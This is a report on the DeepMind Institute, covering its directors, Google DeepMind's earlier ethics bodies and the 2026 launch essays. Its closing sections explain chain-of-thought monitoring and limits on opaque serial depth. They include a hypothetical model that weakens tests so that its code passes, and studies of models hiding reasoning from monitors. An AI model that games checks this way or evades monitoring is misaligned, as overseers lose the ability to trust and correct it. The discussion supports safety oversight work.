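# The DeepMind Institute: who runs it, what it publishes and how it differs from Google DeepMind's safety teams

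## Google DeepMind and its earlier ethics and advisory bodies, 2010 to 2025

The DeepMind Institute (DMI) is a publishing platform for essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Researchers at Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, launched it on 16 September 2026. Its three directors are Demis Hassabis, James Manyika and Shane Legg, who is also managing editor. The DMI home page carries a disclaimer that the essays are "conversation starters" and should not be taken as Google's official view.

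Between 2014 and 2019, Google and DeepMind set up four bodies to consider how AI might affect society, none of which is known to be still active. DeepMind's managers also spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but did not get it.

### From DeepMind to Google DeepMind

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Hassabis recalled in a message to staff, which DeepMind later published, that many people then thought of this as "a farfetched science fiction technology". The founders struggled to raise money. They eventually raised £2m, including £1.4m from the American investor Peter Thiel, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine 1843.

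Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. It confirmed the deal but not the price, which press reports put at between $400 million and $500 million, according to AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). The magazine *1843* later reported a price of $600 million.

For the next nine years DeepMind worked apart from Google Brain, Google's other large AI research team. In April 2023 Google merged the two as Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier. The merged laboratory makes Gemini, the family of models behind Google's AI products. Most of the bodies described below date from before the merger, when DeepMind was mainly a research laboratory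 with few products to oversee.

### What "AGI" and "think tank" mean

AGI has no agreed definition. The institute's directors define it as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, as Constantin reported in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that outperformed humans at most paid work but lacked an ability that few jobs require could meet OpenAI's definition but not the institute's.

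Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (2024) with Meredith Ringel Morris and six colleagues. The paper defines AGI in levels, rating a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. An "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper rated the chatbots of the time as "emerging" AGI, the lowest level. Under this scheme, whether AGI has arrived depends on which level is meant. In September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived, Constantin reported.

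A think tank is an organisation that publishes research and argument meant to inform public policy and debate. Older ones, such as the Brookings Institution in Washington, are legally separate from the companies and governments that fund them, although people still argue about how much the funders influence them. Google and DeepMind call the institute a "platform", while some of the press called it a think tank. A French report, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026), introduced it as a think tank inside the company, which fits badly with the usual idea of a think tank as a separate organisation.

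### The three directors up to 2025

Legg, a New Zealander, helped name the field. In the early 2000s the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, for whom Legg had once worked, wanted a title for a book about machines that could think as broadly as humans. Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but few people noticed. Goertzel's book and the conferences that grew up around the same circle spread the term.

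In 2007 Legg and his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter, proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence. It adds up how well an agent would do in every environment that a computer could simulate. Each environment's score is weighted by 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. No general procedure can find that shortest program, so nobody can calculate the total exactly. Legg has since kept to the idea behind the measure, that intelligence means doing well at many tasks rather than excelling at one. He took his doctorate in Switzerland in 2008 with a thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*, then moved to University College London, where he met Hassabis.

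In 2011, when DeepMind was a start-up about a year old, Legg gave an interview on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Asked about the chance that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, he separated extinction within about a year of human-level AI from extinction in the far future. He put the chance of the former at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

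Hassabis came to AI through games. As a boy in London in 1988, he programmed his Amiga computer to play the board game Othello, and the program beat his younger brother, he told Fast Company Middle East. He designed commercial video games, ran his own studio, and earned a doctorate in neuroscience before founding DeepMind. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2024, Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He also co-founded Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, and works a second shift from 10 p.m. to 4 a.m. on side projects, according to Fortune (2026). He ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he became chair, Axios reported.

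Manyika has worked mostly outside AI laboratories. He was born in Zimbabwe, studied robotics at Oxford and then spent more than two decades at the consulting firm McKinsey. There he led the firm's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, which is known for its studies of automation and jobs. Google hired him in 2022 as a senior vice president for technology and society, and later gave him responsibility for its research division as well. In 2023 and 2024 he co-chaired the United Nations' advisory body on AI.

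All three signed the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### The ethics board promised at the sale

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling to Google. On paper, the board may have been the most powerful body in this history. The two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, according to a person familiar with the deal, quoted by 1843 and cited by 9to5Google. The agreement was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also put any AGI DeepMind might create under the sole control of an ethics board.

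That account is plausible but hard to check. 1843's reporter spoke to 25 people, most on condition of anonymity, and Hassabis refused several requests for an interview. Neither company has published the contract.

The membership was also unclear. In 2016 Hassabis said that the internal board was made up of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and that their names would probably come out "shortly", according to MIT Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He was also trying to set up an external board that several computing companies would share. The closest thing to such a board was the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that DeepMind, Google and other technology companies founded in September 2016. It has no authority over its members. Hassabis said in the same article that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when they planned experiments.

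The board members' names did not become public. In October 2017 Silicon Republic, drawing on a report in The Guardian, wrote that the board had first met in early 2016 and that its members and the subjects of its discussions were still unknown. The board is not known to have published anything, and neither company has said whether or when it stopped meeting. Secrecy may have spared its members some lobbying, but it also prevented outsiders from knowing whether the board had ever changed a decision.

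### The reviewers of DeepMind Health

The second body had much less power but did far more in public. DeepMind opened a health division in 2016 and built Streams, a phone app that warns hospital staff when a patient's kidneys may be failing. The Royal Free hospital trust in London gave the company the records of about 1.6 million patients for the app. In July 2017 the British data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law by sharing them.

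DeepMind had by then appointed nine unpaid public figures as independent reviewers of its health work. The former Liberal Democrat MP Julian Huppert chaired the panel, and its members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. The panel could question staff, look at contracts and pay outside experts to examine the technology. It could not stop a project, but it issued a public report each year.

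The panel published two reports. The first, in July 2017, drew on a security audit the panel had commissioned. In the second, in June 2018, the panel pressed DeepMind on how its health division planned to make money and how independent the division was from Google, both of which the company had left vague. These questions had practical consequences because four hospital trusts had signed up to Streams by the end of 2017, according to DeepMind (2017).

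In November 2018, five months after the second report, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. The panel ended with the move. A spokesperson said the panel had suited a British business but was unlikely to be the right structure for a global one. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't address the reviewers' question about distance from Google. The move put the team inside Google and ended the independent review that had raised the question.

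### DeepMind Ethics & Society

Of all the earlier bodies, DeepMind Ethics & Society most resembles the institute. Verity Harding and Sean Legassick announced the research unit in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017), a post on DeepMind's site dated 3 October. It aimed to give practical help to engineers who wanted to build AI ethically, and to let the public foresee AI's effects and help steer them. Harding had led public policy for Google's European business and Legassick was a technology consultant, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017).

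The unit was probably not a response to the trouble over patient records, though the title of that report suggests that some of the press took it for one. Temperton found in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (2017) that the unit had been in development for 18 months, so work on it began in the spring of 2016, more than a year before the regulator's ruling. The ruling may have affected the timing of its launch.

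The unit started with about eight staff, and DeepMind planned to have around 25 within a year. Six unpaid outside fellows advised it. They were the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had popularised the idea that AI could cause human extinction, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the computer scientist Edward Felten, the climate diplomat Christiana Figueres, and James Manyika, then at McKinsey. Manyika is one of the three directors of the DeepMind Institute, whose closest predecessor was this unit.

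The fellows' role was to advise. A blog post by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology, highlighted that DeepMind described them as independent advisers who would help to provide oversight. But the launch announcement gave neither the fellows nor the unit any say over what DeepMind built or sold. Legassick and Harding promised research, funding for other people's research, and a set of principles drawn up with the fellows and outside academics. One principle was that DeepMind would not try to influence the results of studies it paid for.

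The unit published little for a group with such plans. It supported work on public engagement by the Royal Society of Arts, a British charity, which published *Artificial Intelligence: Real Public Engagement* in 2018 and later ran a citizens' jury on automated decisions. DeepMind seems not to have announced that the unit had closed, but the unit's name gradually disappeared from its public work. Ethics researchers at Google DeepMind continued to publish, including a book-length report on AI assistants in 2024, but they did so as employees of the laboratory, without a board of outside fellows.

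### Google's external council of 2019

Google's own advisory body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, was the shortest-lived. Google announced it on 26 March 2019. ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* traced the council to Google's wish to avoid another backlash like the one in 2018, when thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. The council was to have eight members and meet four times that year, and Google did not commit to following its advice. Its subjects were to include military work, the use of AI by authoritarian states and unequal results from algorithms, as Piper reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

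The members came from outside the company, and Google named all of them at the start. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the former diplomat William Burns. Two of the appointments caused controversy. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her remarks about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived the dispute about military work, according to an extract from Piper's article on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website. One member, the behavioural economist Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days.

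Google cancelled the council on 4 April, after little more than a week. It had not met or published anything. Its design was weak even apart from James, who is often the focus of accounts of the episode. Four meetings in a year would have left eight part-time advisers very little time to learn about a company of Google's size.

### The talks on autonomy

Meanwhile, DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure of the kind that nonprofit groups use. They reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. In May 2021, Parmy Olson revealed in The Wall Street Journal that Google had called off the talks. The Verge also covered the story in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021).

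Hassabis told staff in April that ethical review of DeepMind's work would go to a council made up mostly of Google executives. This arrangement was closer to the internal councils that review Google's models today than to anything the founders had asked for in 2014. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) suggested that Google's motive was control of the technology. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI the key to the company's future, and its parent, Alphabet, had invested billions of dollars in it, so Google had little reason to give up control. The merger with Google Brain two years later ended DeepMind's remaining separation from Google.

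### What the cases had in common

None of these bodies had both power and publicly known members. The 2014 board may have had authority over AGI, but the public never learned who sat on it. Google and DeepMind did name the outside fellows and the outside members of the health panel and the 2019 council, but these people could only advise or report.

All of them also existed only as long as the company they were meant to examine allowed it. Google cancelled the council when it became an embarrassment. The health panel ended in a reorganisation, and nothing suggests that DeepMind closed it to silence it, but its members had no way to keep it going. The 2014 contract might have been an exception, since a contract binds both sides, but if it was still in force in 2021, it did not get DeepMind the independence its managers wanted.

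It is hard to generalise from four bodies and one failed negotiation, especially as the bodies had different jobs. A board that meets in secret may also have more influence than outsiders can see. The health reviewers are the best evidence that such an arrangement can work for a while. They had access, a budget and a duty to publish, and in two years they published questions that DeepMind had not answered by itself. The institute has taken over the publishing, but it has no panel of outside reviewers. Manyika, who advised DeepMind from outside in 2017, now helps to direct the institute as a Google executive.

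## August and September 2026: the change of leadership and the launch of the institute

On 5 August 2026, six weeks before the institute opened, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. He became the laboratory's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over running the laboratory.

### The reorganisation of 5 August

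Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in its early years and was already Alphabet's chief AI architect. He is now a senior vice president and oversees the development of Gemini. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Kavukcuoglu answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and does not have the title of chief executive. That title was one of the last signs that DeepMind, whose managers spent years asking Google for more independence, had once been a separate company.

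In a note to staff explaining the move, Hassabis said he believed that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity, Nolan reported. According to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), a story by the Indian news agency ANI, he said leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on the broader development of AGI. He also planned to spend more time at his drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs.

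Pichai said the change would speed up Alphabet's work on AGI and on AI in general, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*. He pointed to strong demand for Gemini, whose app had passed 950 million monthly users, and said Hassabis was the best person for his new task. Google published both men's messages on its blog as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026).

Press reports described a company in more difficulty than that title suggests. Nolan reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, had missed its June launch date and was still not out. Two of the laboratory's best-known researchers had left for competitors. Noam Shazeer, who helped to lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been trying to motivate staff, as he did after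 ChatGPT appeared in 2022, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the news of the reorganisation.

These accounts are compatible. Nolan wrote that the new titles formalised a shift Hassabis was making from daily management towards AGI strategy and science, so Hassabis's own explanation is credible. The late model and the departures gave Pichai a good reason to want a full-time manager for Gemini, but they do not show that he pushed Hassabis out. Both notes were also messages to a worried workforce, and neither writer had much reason to dwell on what had gone wrong.

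Jeff Dean's departure was announced the same day. Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with three other prominent Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The new company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power. According to Nolan, Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company left room for decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest. Dean's former colleagues launched the institute inside Google six weeks after his departure was announced.

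It is unclear when work on the institute began, or whether Hassabis had it in mind when he changed jobs, but his new post left him freer to write and speak about AGI. *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* described the institute as a new outlet for his campaign to prepare society for AGI, and quoted him in its headline on a "non-zero" probability of disaster.

### The call for a slowdown

The institute opened during an unusually public argument about the speed of AI development. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the release of frontier models, the most capable models of the time, without stopping development altogether. He did so on his personal website, according to The Straits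 Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported a voluntary slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI workers had already petitioned the American government about the pace of the work.

On 15 September, the day before the institute's launch, the press reported that the researcher Bilal Chughtai had resigned from Google DeepMind.

Neither event is known to have caused the launch. Google could hardly have commissioned and edited a set of long essays in the four days after Amodei's post, so the work must have started earlier. The timing did affect how people received the institute. Reporters asked Legg about Amodei's proposal. The Ukrainian report *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) placed the essays in a debate that was moving from general concern to specific proposals for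 disclosure and outside scrutiny.

### The launch on 16 September

Google gave Axios the announcement in advance. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the institute wanted to make complex academic research accessible to the public and show the range of opinion among researchers. The website opened with the slogan "Bold thinking on AGI from the lab that pioneered the field".

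The institute launched with five pieces: an introduction by the three directors and four essays, on the readability of AI reasoning, economic policy, utopian thought and frontier model testing. Сизов counted four essays, while 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times's coverage, counted three. The lower count probably excludes Hassabis's essay on testing, which had already appeared on X.

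All three directors hold senior posts at Google or Alphabet. Legg is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist and takes part in its internal safety councils. Hassabis holds the two posts he took up in August. Manyika is Google's president of research, labs, technology and society, a job that covers much of Google's research outside Google DeepMind. Kavukcuoglu, who oversees Gemini, Google's most important set of models, is not a director.

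Legg is the only one of the three directors who head the institute to have a second role there. As managing editor, he is in charge of what it publishes. Many publications separate these jobs, so that an editor answers to a publisher or a board and can also resist them. At the institute, as far as is publicly known, the managing editor answers to a group of three that includes himself. This makes for quick decisions and puts someone who has thought about AGI for more than twenty years in charge of the essays. But an author who disagrees with Legg about an edit can appeal only to Hassabis and Manyika, who are his colleagues.

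### The argument of the launch essay

In the institute's first essay, *Introducing the DeepMind Institute*, Legg, Manyika and Hassabis explain why they started the institute. They begin with their definition of AGI and say that a system meeting it is near.

The directors accept that present systems are not AGI. They concede that the technology lacks consistency and creativity, and it still fails at some basic tasks. A model may solve a hard mathematics problem and then make a mistake that a child would avoid. Such a model is not AGI by the directors' definition, which requires the whole range of human abilities, but they "expect those gaps to be closed soon".

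The directors name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and a model with extensive knowledge of biology might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The directors also name a longer-term risk, "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems". If AI systems do much of the design work for their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, and people will have less time to test one before the next is ready. Google has an interest in research on self-improving AI as well as a worry about it. Constantin noted that only a month before, a DeepMind executive had linked the company's spending on AI to self-improving machines.

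The directors believe AGI is near and the stakes are high, and they conclude that "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate are required to arrive at a consensus" about the opportunities and the dangers. Engineers cannot settle by themselves how a society should share the gains from AI or what it should want from the technology, so the directors ask for work from many disciplines. They are offering researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and elsewhere a place to publish, and they expect these authors to disagree with one another and to change their minds as evidence comes in.

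Much of the essay's urgency depends on the claim that AGI is near. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away could still accept part of the argument, since the cybersecurity and biological risks come from existing systems, but would have much less reason to want a broad debate now about AGI and about work and human purpose in a world that has it. Legg's own forecast is also less confident than the essay's tone. He gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. That is probably an easier standard than the essay's, which is every capability of the human brain, so his odds for the essay's kind of AGI by that date should be no better than even.

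The essay also assumes that somebody will build AGI. The directors call this "a critical moment to ensure we build AGI safely" and to ensure that its benefits far outweigh the risks. Coxon and others who left the industry that autumn doubted that companies racing one another could do this. Readers who share that doubt will want to debate whether to continue, and on what conditions, before debating how to prepare. The directors' promise to publish disagreement leaves room for that debate, but their own essay starts with how to prepare.

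### Legg on slowing down and on whether AGI has arrived

Legg was more direct in his interview with the Financial Times, saying that AI capabilities were advancing very fast and that the industry could not let them get ahead of safety measures. Asked about Amodei's proposal, he called it "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", Constantin reported. He added that people still had to seriously work out how a slowdown would operate, according to 凤凰网.

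Legg's endorsement was cautious and committed Google to nothing. He left the hard practical questions open. Companies would have to agree on which models a slowdown covers and how long it lasts, and each would need some way to know that the others were complying. A company that slowed down alone would mostly lose ground to its competitors. Still, a founder of Google DeepMind treated a rival's call for restraint as a serious option when Google's flagship model had been running late and the company had strong commercial reasons to hurry. In his launch essay, Hassabis also allowed for a coordinated slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough, and Axios reported in December that he had backed Amodei's call.

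Legg was firmer about claims that AGI had already arrived, which he thought premature. OpenAI had recently released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the world was now in the AGI era. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, cited Astra as evidence that AGI had arrived. Legg granted that companies define AGI differently and that the new models could do impressive things, but he did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition, which is based on economically valuable work.

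Legg's use of OpenAI's definition strengthens his point, because he did not have to persuade Brockman to adopt a new one. A system that met the institute's definition could presumably do most paid mental work, so a model that fails OpenAI's test should also fail the institute's. But there is no agreed test for when a model outperforms people at most valuable work, and Legg was judging a competitor's product. Brockman and Huang also had commercial interests, since OpenAI sells Astra and Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on.

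Legg said he was keeping to his forecast of even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He had given the same forecast in a 2011 LessWrong interview, when few researchers took the idea seriously. By September 2026 it was among the more cautious forecasts at the leading companies.

He also told the newspaper that the institute was opening now because the public had begun to take the possibility of powerful general intelligence seriously, so it was time for a wider social discussion. The institute would explain DeepMind's technical research in terms that more people could understand, and it would invite outside experts to take part. Companies often explain their research to the public, but an open debate with outsiders is harder because some of them will argue that the laboratory is wrong.

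### Manyika on the race and on international cooperation

According to 凤凰网, Manyika told the Financial Times that the only AI race Google wanted to be in was the race to get the technology right. That is hard to reconcile with what Pichai told staff in August, when he assured them that Google had the talent, computing power and distribution to compete, and presented the change of leadership as a way to move faster. Manyika may well have been sincere about his own priorities, but Google is also in a commercial race, and the people who run the institute cannot take it out of that race.

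Manyika and Legg both stressed to Axios that AI is an international matter. Manyika said he did not know how to think about safety and responsibility one country at a time, because everybody will use the technology. Legg said a scientific breakthrough may come from China, Japan or the United States, and that researchers everywhere build on it. Curi linked their remarks to growing calls for international cooperation on AI, including between the United States and its biggest adversary.

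Legg's argument is sound for published science but weaker for frontier models, because companies keep the methods behind those models secret and governments increasingly treat them as strategic assets. The directors also seem to differ in emphasis about how to begin. Hassabis proposed in his launch essay that the United States should lead a body to set standards for frontier AI, while Manyika described the problem as belonging to all of humanity. The two positions could be compatible if other countries later join or copy the American body, but it is unclear whether they would accept standards written by the United States.

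### What the institute is as an organisation

The institute's home page describes it as a platform that researchers from Google and Google DeepMind started to publish and discuss ideas about a world with AGI. The word "institute" usually suggests something larger, with its own staff, premises and budget.

So far the institute consists of a website with essays and the people responsible for them, so "platform" is the more accurate word. "Started by researchers" is also accurate, but it may wrongly suggest that staff set up the project among themselves. The three people in charge are a president of Google, the chair of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist.

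The institute is probably legally part of Google. No separate legal entity is publicly known, and the home page names no other company or charity. The site is on DeepMind's own web domain, and its privacy and terms of use links lead to Google's general policies. Those links are only weak evidence, since a legally separate subsidiary could also use its parent's policies.

Google has not published the institute's budget or said how many people work on it. It has named no officers besides the three directors and has announced no governing board or outside advisory group. The site's "About" link led to the launch essay on the first day and still did on 19 November, when the institute published *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026). By then the site had grown enough to sort its essays into six categories, from safety to science and mathematics.

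The lack of detail may be innocent. A website whose authors mostly draw salaries elsewhere needs little money and few staff, and the institute may have no separate budget to disclose. Still, DeepMind disclosed more about the staff and advisers of its Ethics & Society unit when the unit launched in 2017.

The missing details matter most for judging how long the institute will last and who could change its course. If it were a separate legal entity, its directors would owe it legal duties, and outsiders might be able to read its accounts. A fixed budget over several years would protect it if Google's priorities changed. If it has neither, it depends on the continued support of Google's management and on the standing of Legg, Hassabis and Manyika within the company. Their standing is considerable, but the August reorganisation showed how quickly Google can change even its most senior posts.

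## The four essays published at the launch

Six people wrote the four essays that accompanied the directors' introduction. Two of the essays, one on reasoning and one on testing, propose rules for the companies that build advanced AI. These two overlap because the tests Hassabis proposes would encourage the readable reasoning that Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan want to preserve. Another essay compares economic policies, and the last is about what sort of society people should want AGI to help create.

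### The case for reasoning transparency

Shah is head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, and Dragan is a safety researcher there. Their essay is about whether people will still be able to follow AI systems' reasoning as the systems become more capable. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. According to the summary on the DeepMind Institute home page, Shah and Dragan think people can use this text to watch for scheming and deception, and they want developers to preserve that ability.

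A hypothetical case shows how such a window can help. A company asks a model to repair a program until it passes a set of automatic checks. The model cannot find the fault, so it weakens the checks. Someone who sees only the finished files may not notice for weeks, because programmers often change checks. If the model has written in its reasoning that it will weaken them, a person or a second AI model reading that reasoning as it is written can step in before any harm is done.

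*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a deceptive model often has to write down its plans. Shah, Dragan and Legg put their names to this position paper, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Most language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the layers below. The model does a vast number of calculations at once within a layer, but it can do only a limited number one after another before it reaches the top of the stack and has to produce a token. Shah described today's models as wide but shallow on the 80,000 Hours podcast, according to the technical blog japhba. Reasoning that needs a longer sequence of steps has to go through the written text,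 where people can read it.

New designs could remove that constraint. Two weeks before the institute opened, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quoted a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth". Such a model generally runs its internal state through the same layers several times before it writes anything. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reported that safety researchers thought Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to report on this matter.

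Shah and Dragan argue that the window does not have to shrink. According to Сизов's summary of their essay, they want developers and regulators to confront the safety trade-offs of the new designs directly. They suggest that regulators or developers could limit a model's "opaque serial depth", the amount of step-by-step computation it can do without leaving a readable trace. Or a developer who wanted to use a less readable design could be required to show that people can monitor it just as well.

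### How opaque serial depth works

The term is based on a technical paper, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026). The paper treats a neural network as a circuit, a web of small operations in which some need the results of others. The serial depth is the number of operations on the longest path through the circuit. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest stretch of such a path on which nothing readable appears. The researchers want AI systems with high serial depth and low opaque serial depth, which could reason at length but only in a form that people understand.

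The number of hidden steps depends heavily on the model's design. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model has 60 layers and each layer counts as one step. If the model writes a readable token after every pass through the layers, about 60 steps are hidden at a time. If it instead feeds its internal state back to the first layer and makes 1,000 passes before writing anything, about 60,000 steps are hidden. Other design changes fall between these two cases.

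| Illustrative design, with 60 layers | Longest hidden sequence |
|---|---|
| A readable token after every pass | about 60 steps |
| The layers run 10 times over before each token | about 600 steps |
| Extra links that carry results sideways, within a layer, across 1,000 tokens | about 1,060 steps |
| The internal state goes back to the bottom layer for 1,000 passes | about 60,000 steps |

The figure of 60 for the standard design holds even though the model also uses its internal results for earlier tokens, which nobody can read directly. A layer can use only results from lower in the stack, so every hidden path moves upwards and ends after 60 steps, however many tokens it touches. The sideways links in the third design, which japhba works through, let a path move across tokens as well as up, so the number of tokens is added to the number of layers. If the state is fed back to the bottom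 of the stack, the number of tokens is multiplied by the number of layers instead.

The numbers for real models are much larger, because each layer contains many small operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah provide an algorithm that calculates an upper limit for a given network. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports these limits for two of Google's Gemma models at a text length of 256,000 tokens. For Gemma 4 26B A4B, which writes one token after another, the limit is 21,235 operations. DiffusionGemma starts from a rough block of text and refines it over several rounds. If people cannot interpret what passes from one round to the next, its limit is 608,016 operations, 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B. If they can, the limit falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times.

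This result makes a rule awkward to write. If a regulator allowed, say, twice the present depth, whether a given model was approved would depend on a judgement about what counts as readable, which cannot be calculated. The calculation also assumes that the model's ordinary written text means what it appears to mean. This is probably true of DiffusionGemma, because its chains of thought resemble those of ordinary models, but a rule for all future models could not assume it.

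Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, has tried to define the measure precisely. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version called NLS depth, which an assessor can determine before training from the architecture, the training recipe and how the company plans to run the model. Ordinary later adjustments, such as new instructions or further reinforcement learning, do not change it. Across models with publicly available weights, NLS depth closely tracks the number of layers, with some exceptions, and it has grown slowly in recent years. Redwood's researchers expect it to keep growing slowly if companies continue to enlarge standard models, but designs that reason in internal states could increase it greatly.

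These findings make a limit look more practical. A limit somewhat above today's level would hardly affect standard models but would restrict the designs that worry Shah and Dragan. It would also be fairly easy to enforce, because a company would know whether its model complied before paying to train it. Redwood Research has asked companies to report externally verified information about how far their architectures allow hidden reasoning. Following Google DeepMind, it suggests opaque serial depth as a minimally invasive way to do this. Reporting that single number would reveal less about a model's design than publishing the design itself.

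### Whether readable reasoning is enough

Monitoring depends on the written reasoning reflecting, at least in part, how the model reaches its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it does. The researchers added hints about the right answer to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would not have learned that the hint had changed the answer.

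The experiment weakens Shah and Dragan's case less than those percentages suggest. Using a hint takes very little reasoning, so a model can do it in a single pass without writing it down. A long deception, in which each step depends on the one before, is harder to carry out without writing out the reasoning. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah cite a paper on this point, *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*. But some harmful acts are also simple, and monitoring the chain of thought offers little protection against those.

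OpenAI researchers raised a more serious difficulty in November. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026), with Pachocki among the senior authors, studied two abilities that affect how easy a model is to monitor: reasoning without writing anything down, and controlling what its chain of thought shows. Some changes of architecture improved silent reasoning, as Shah and Dragan would expect, but so did lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that it predicted text better. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the use of text written by other models could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

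If they are right, a limit on depth will not be enough. A model with 60 layers can get better at using those 60 steps without any change in the measure. As Сизов describes the proposals, less transparent systems would have to be shown to be equally monitorable. A standard model below the ceiling might then escape the test even though people were gradually losing the ability to follow it. It would be safer to apply both rules to every frontier model, using the ceiling to catch sudden jumps and the tests to catch slow decline.

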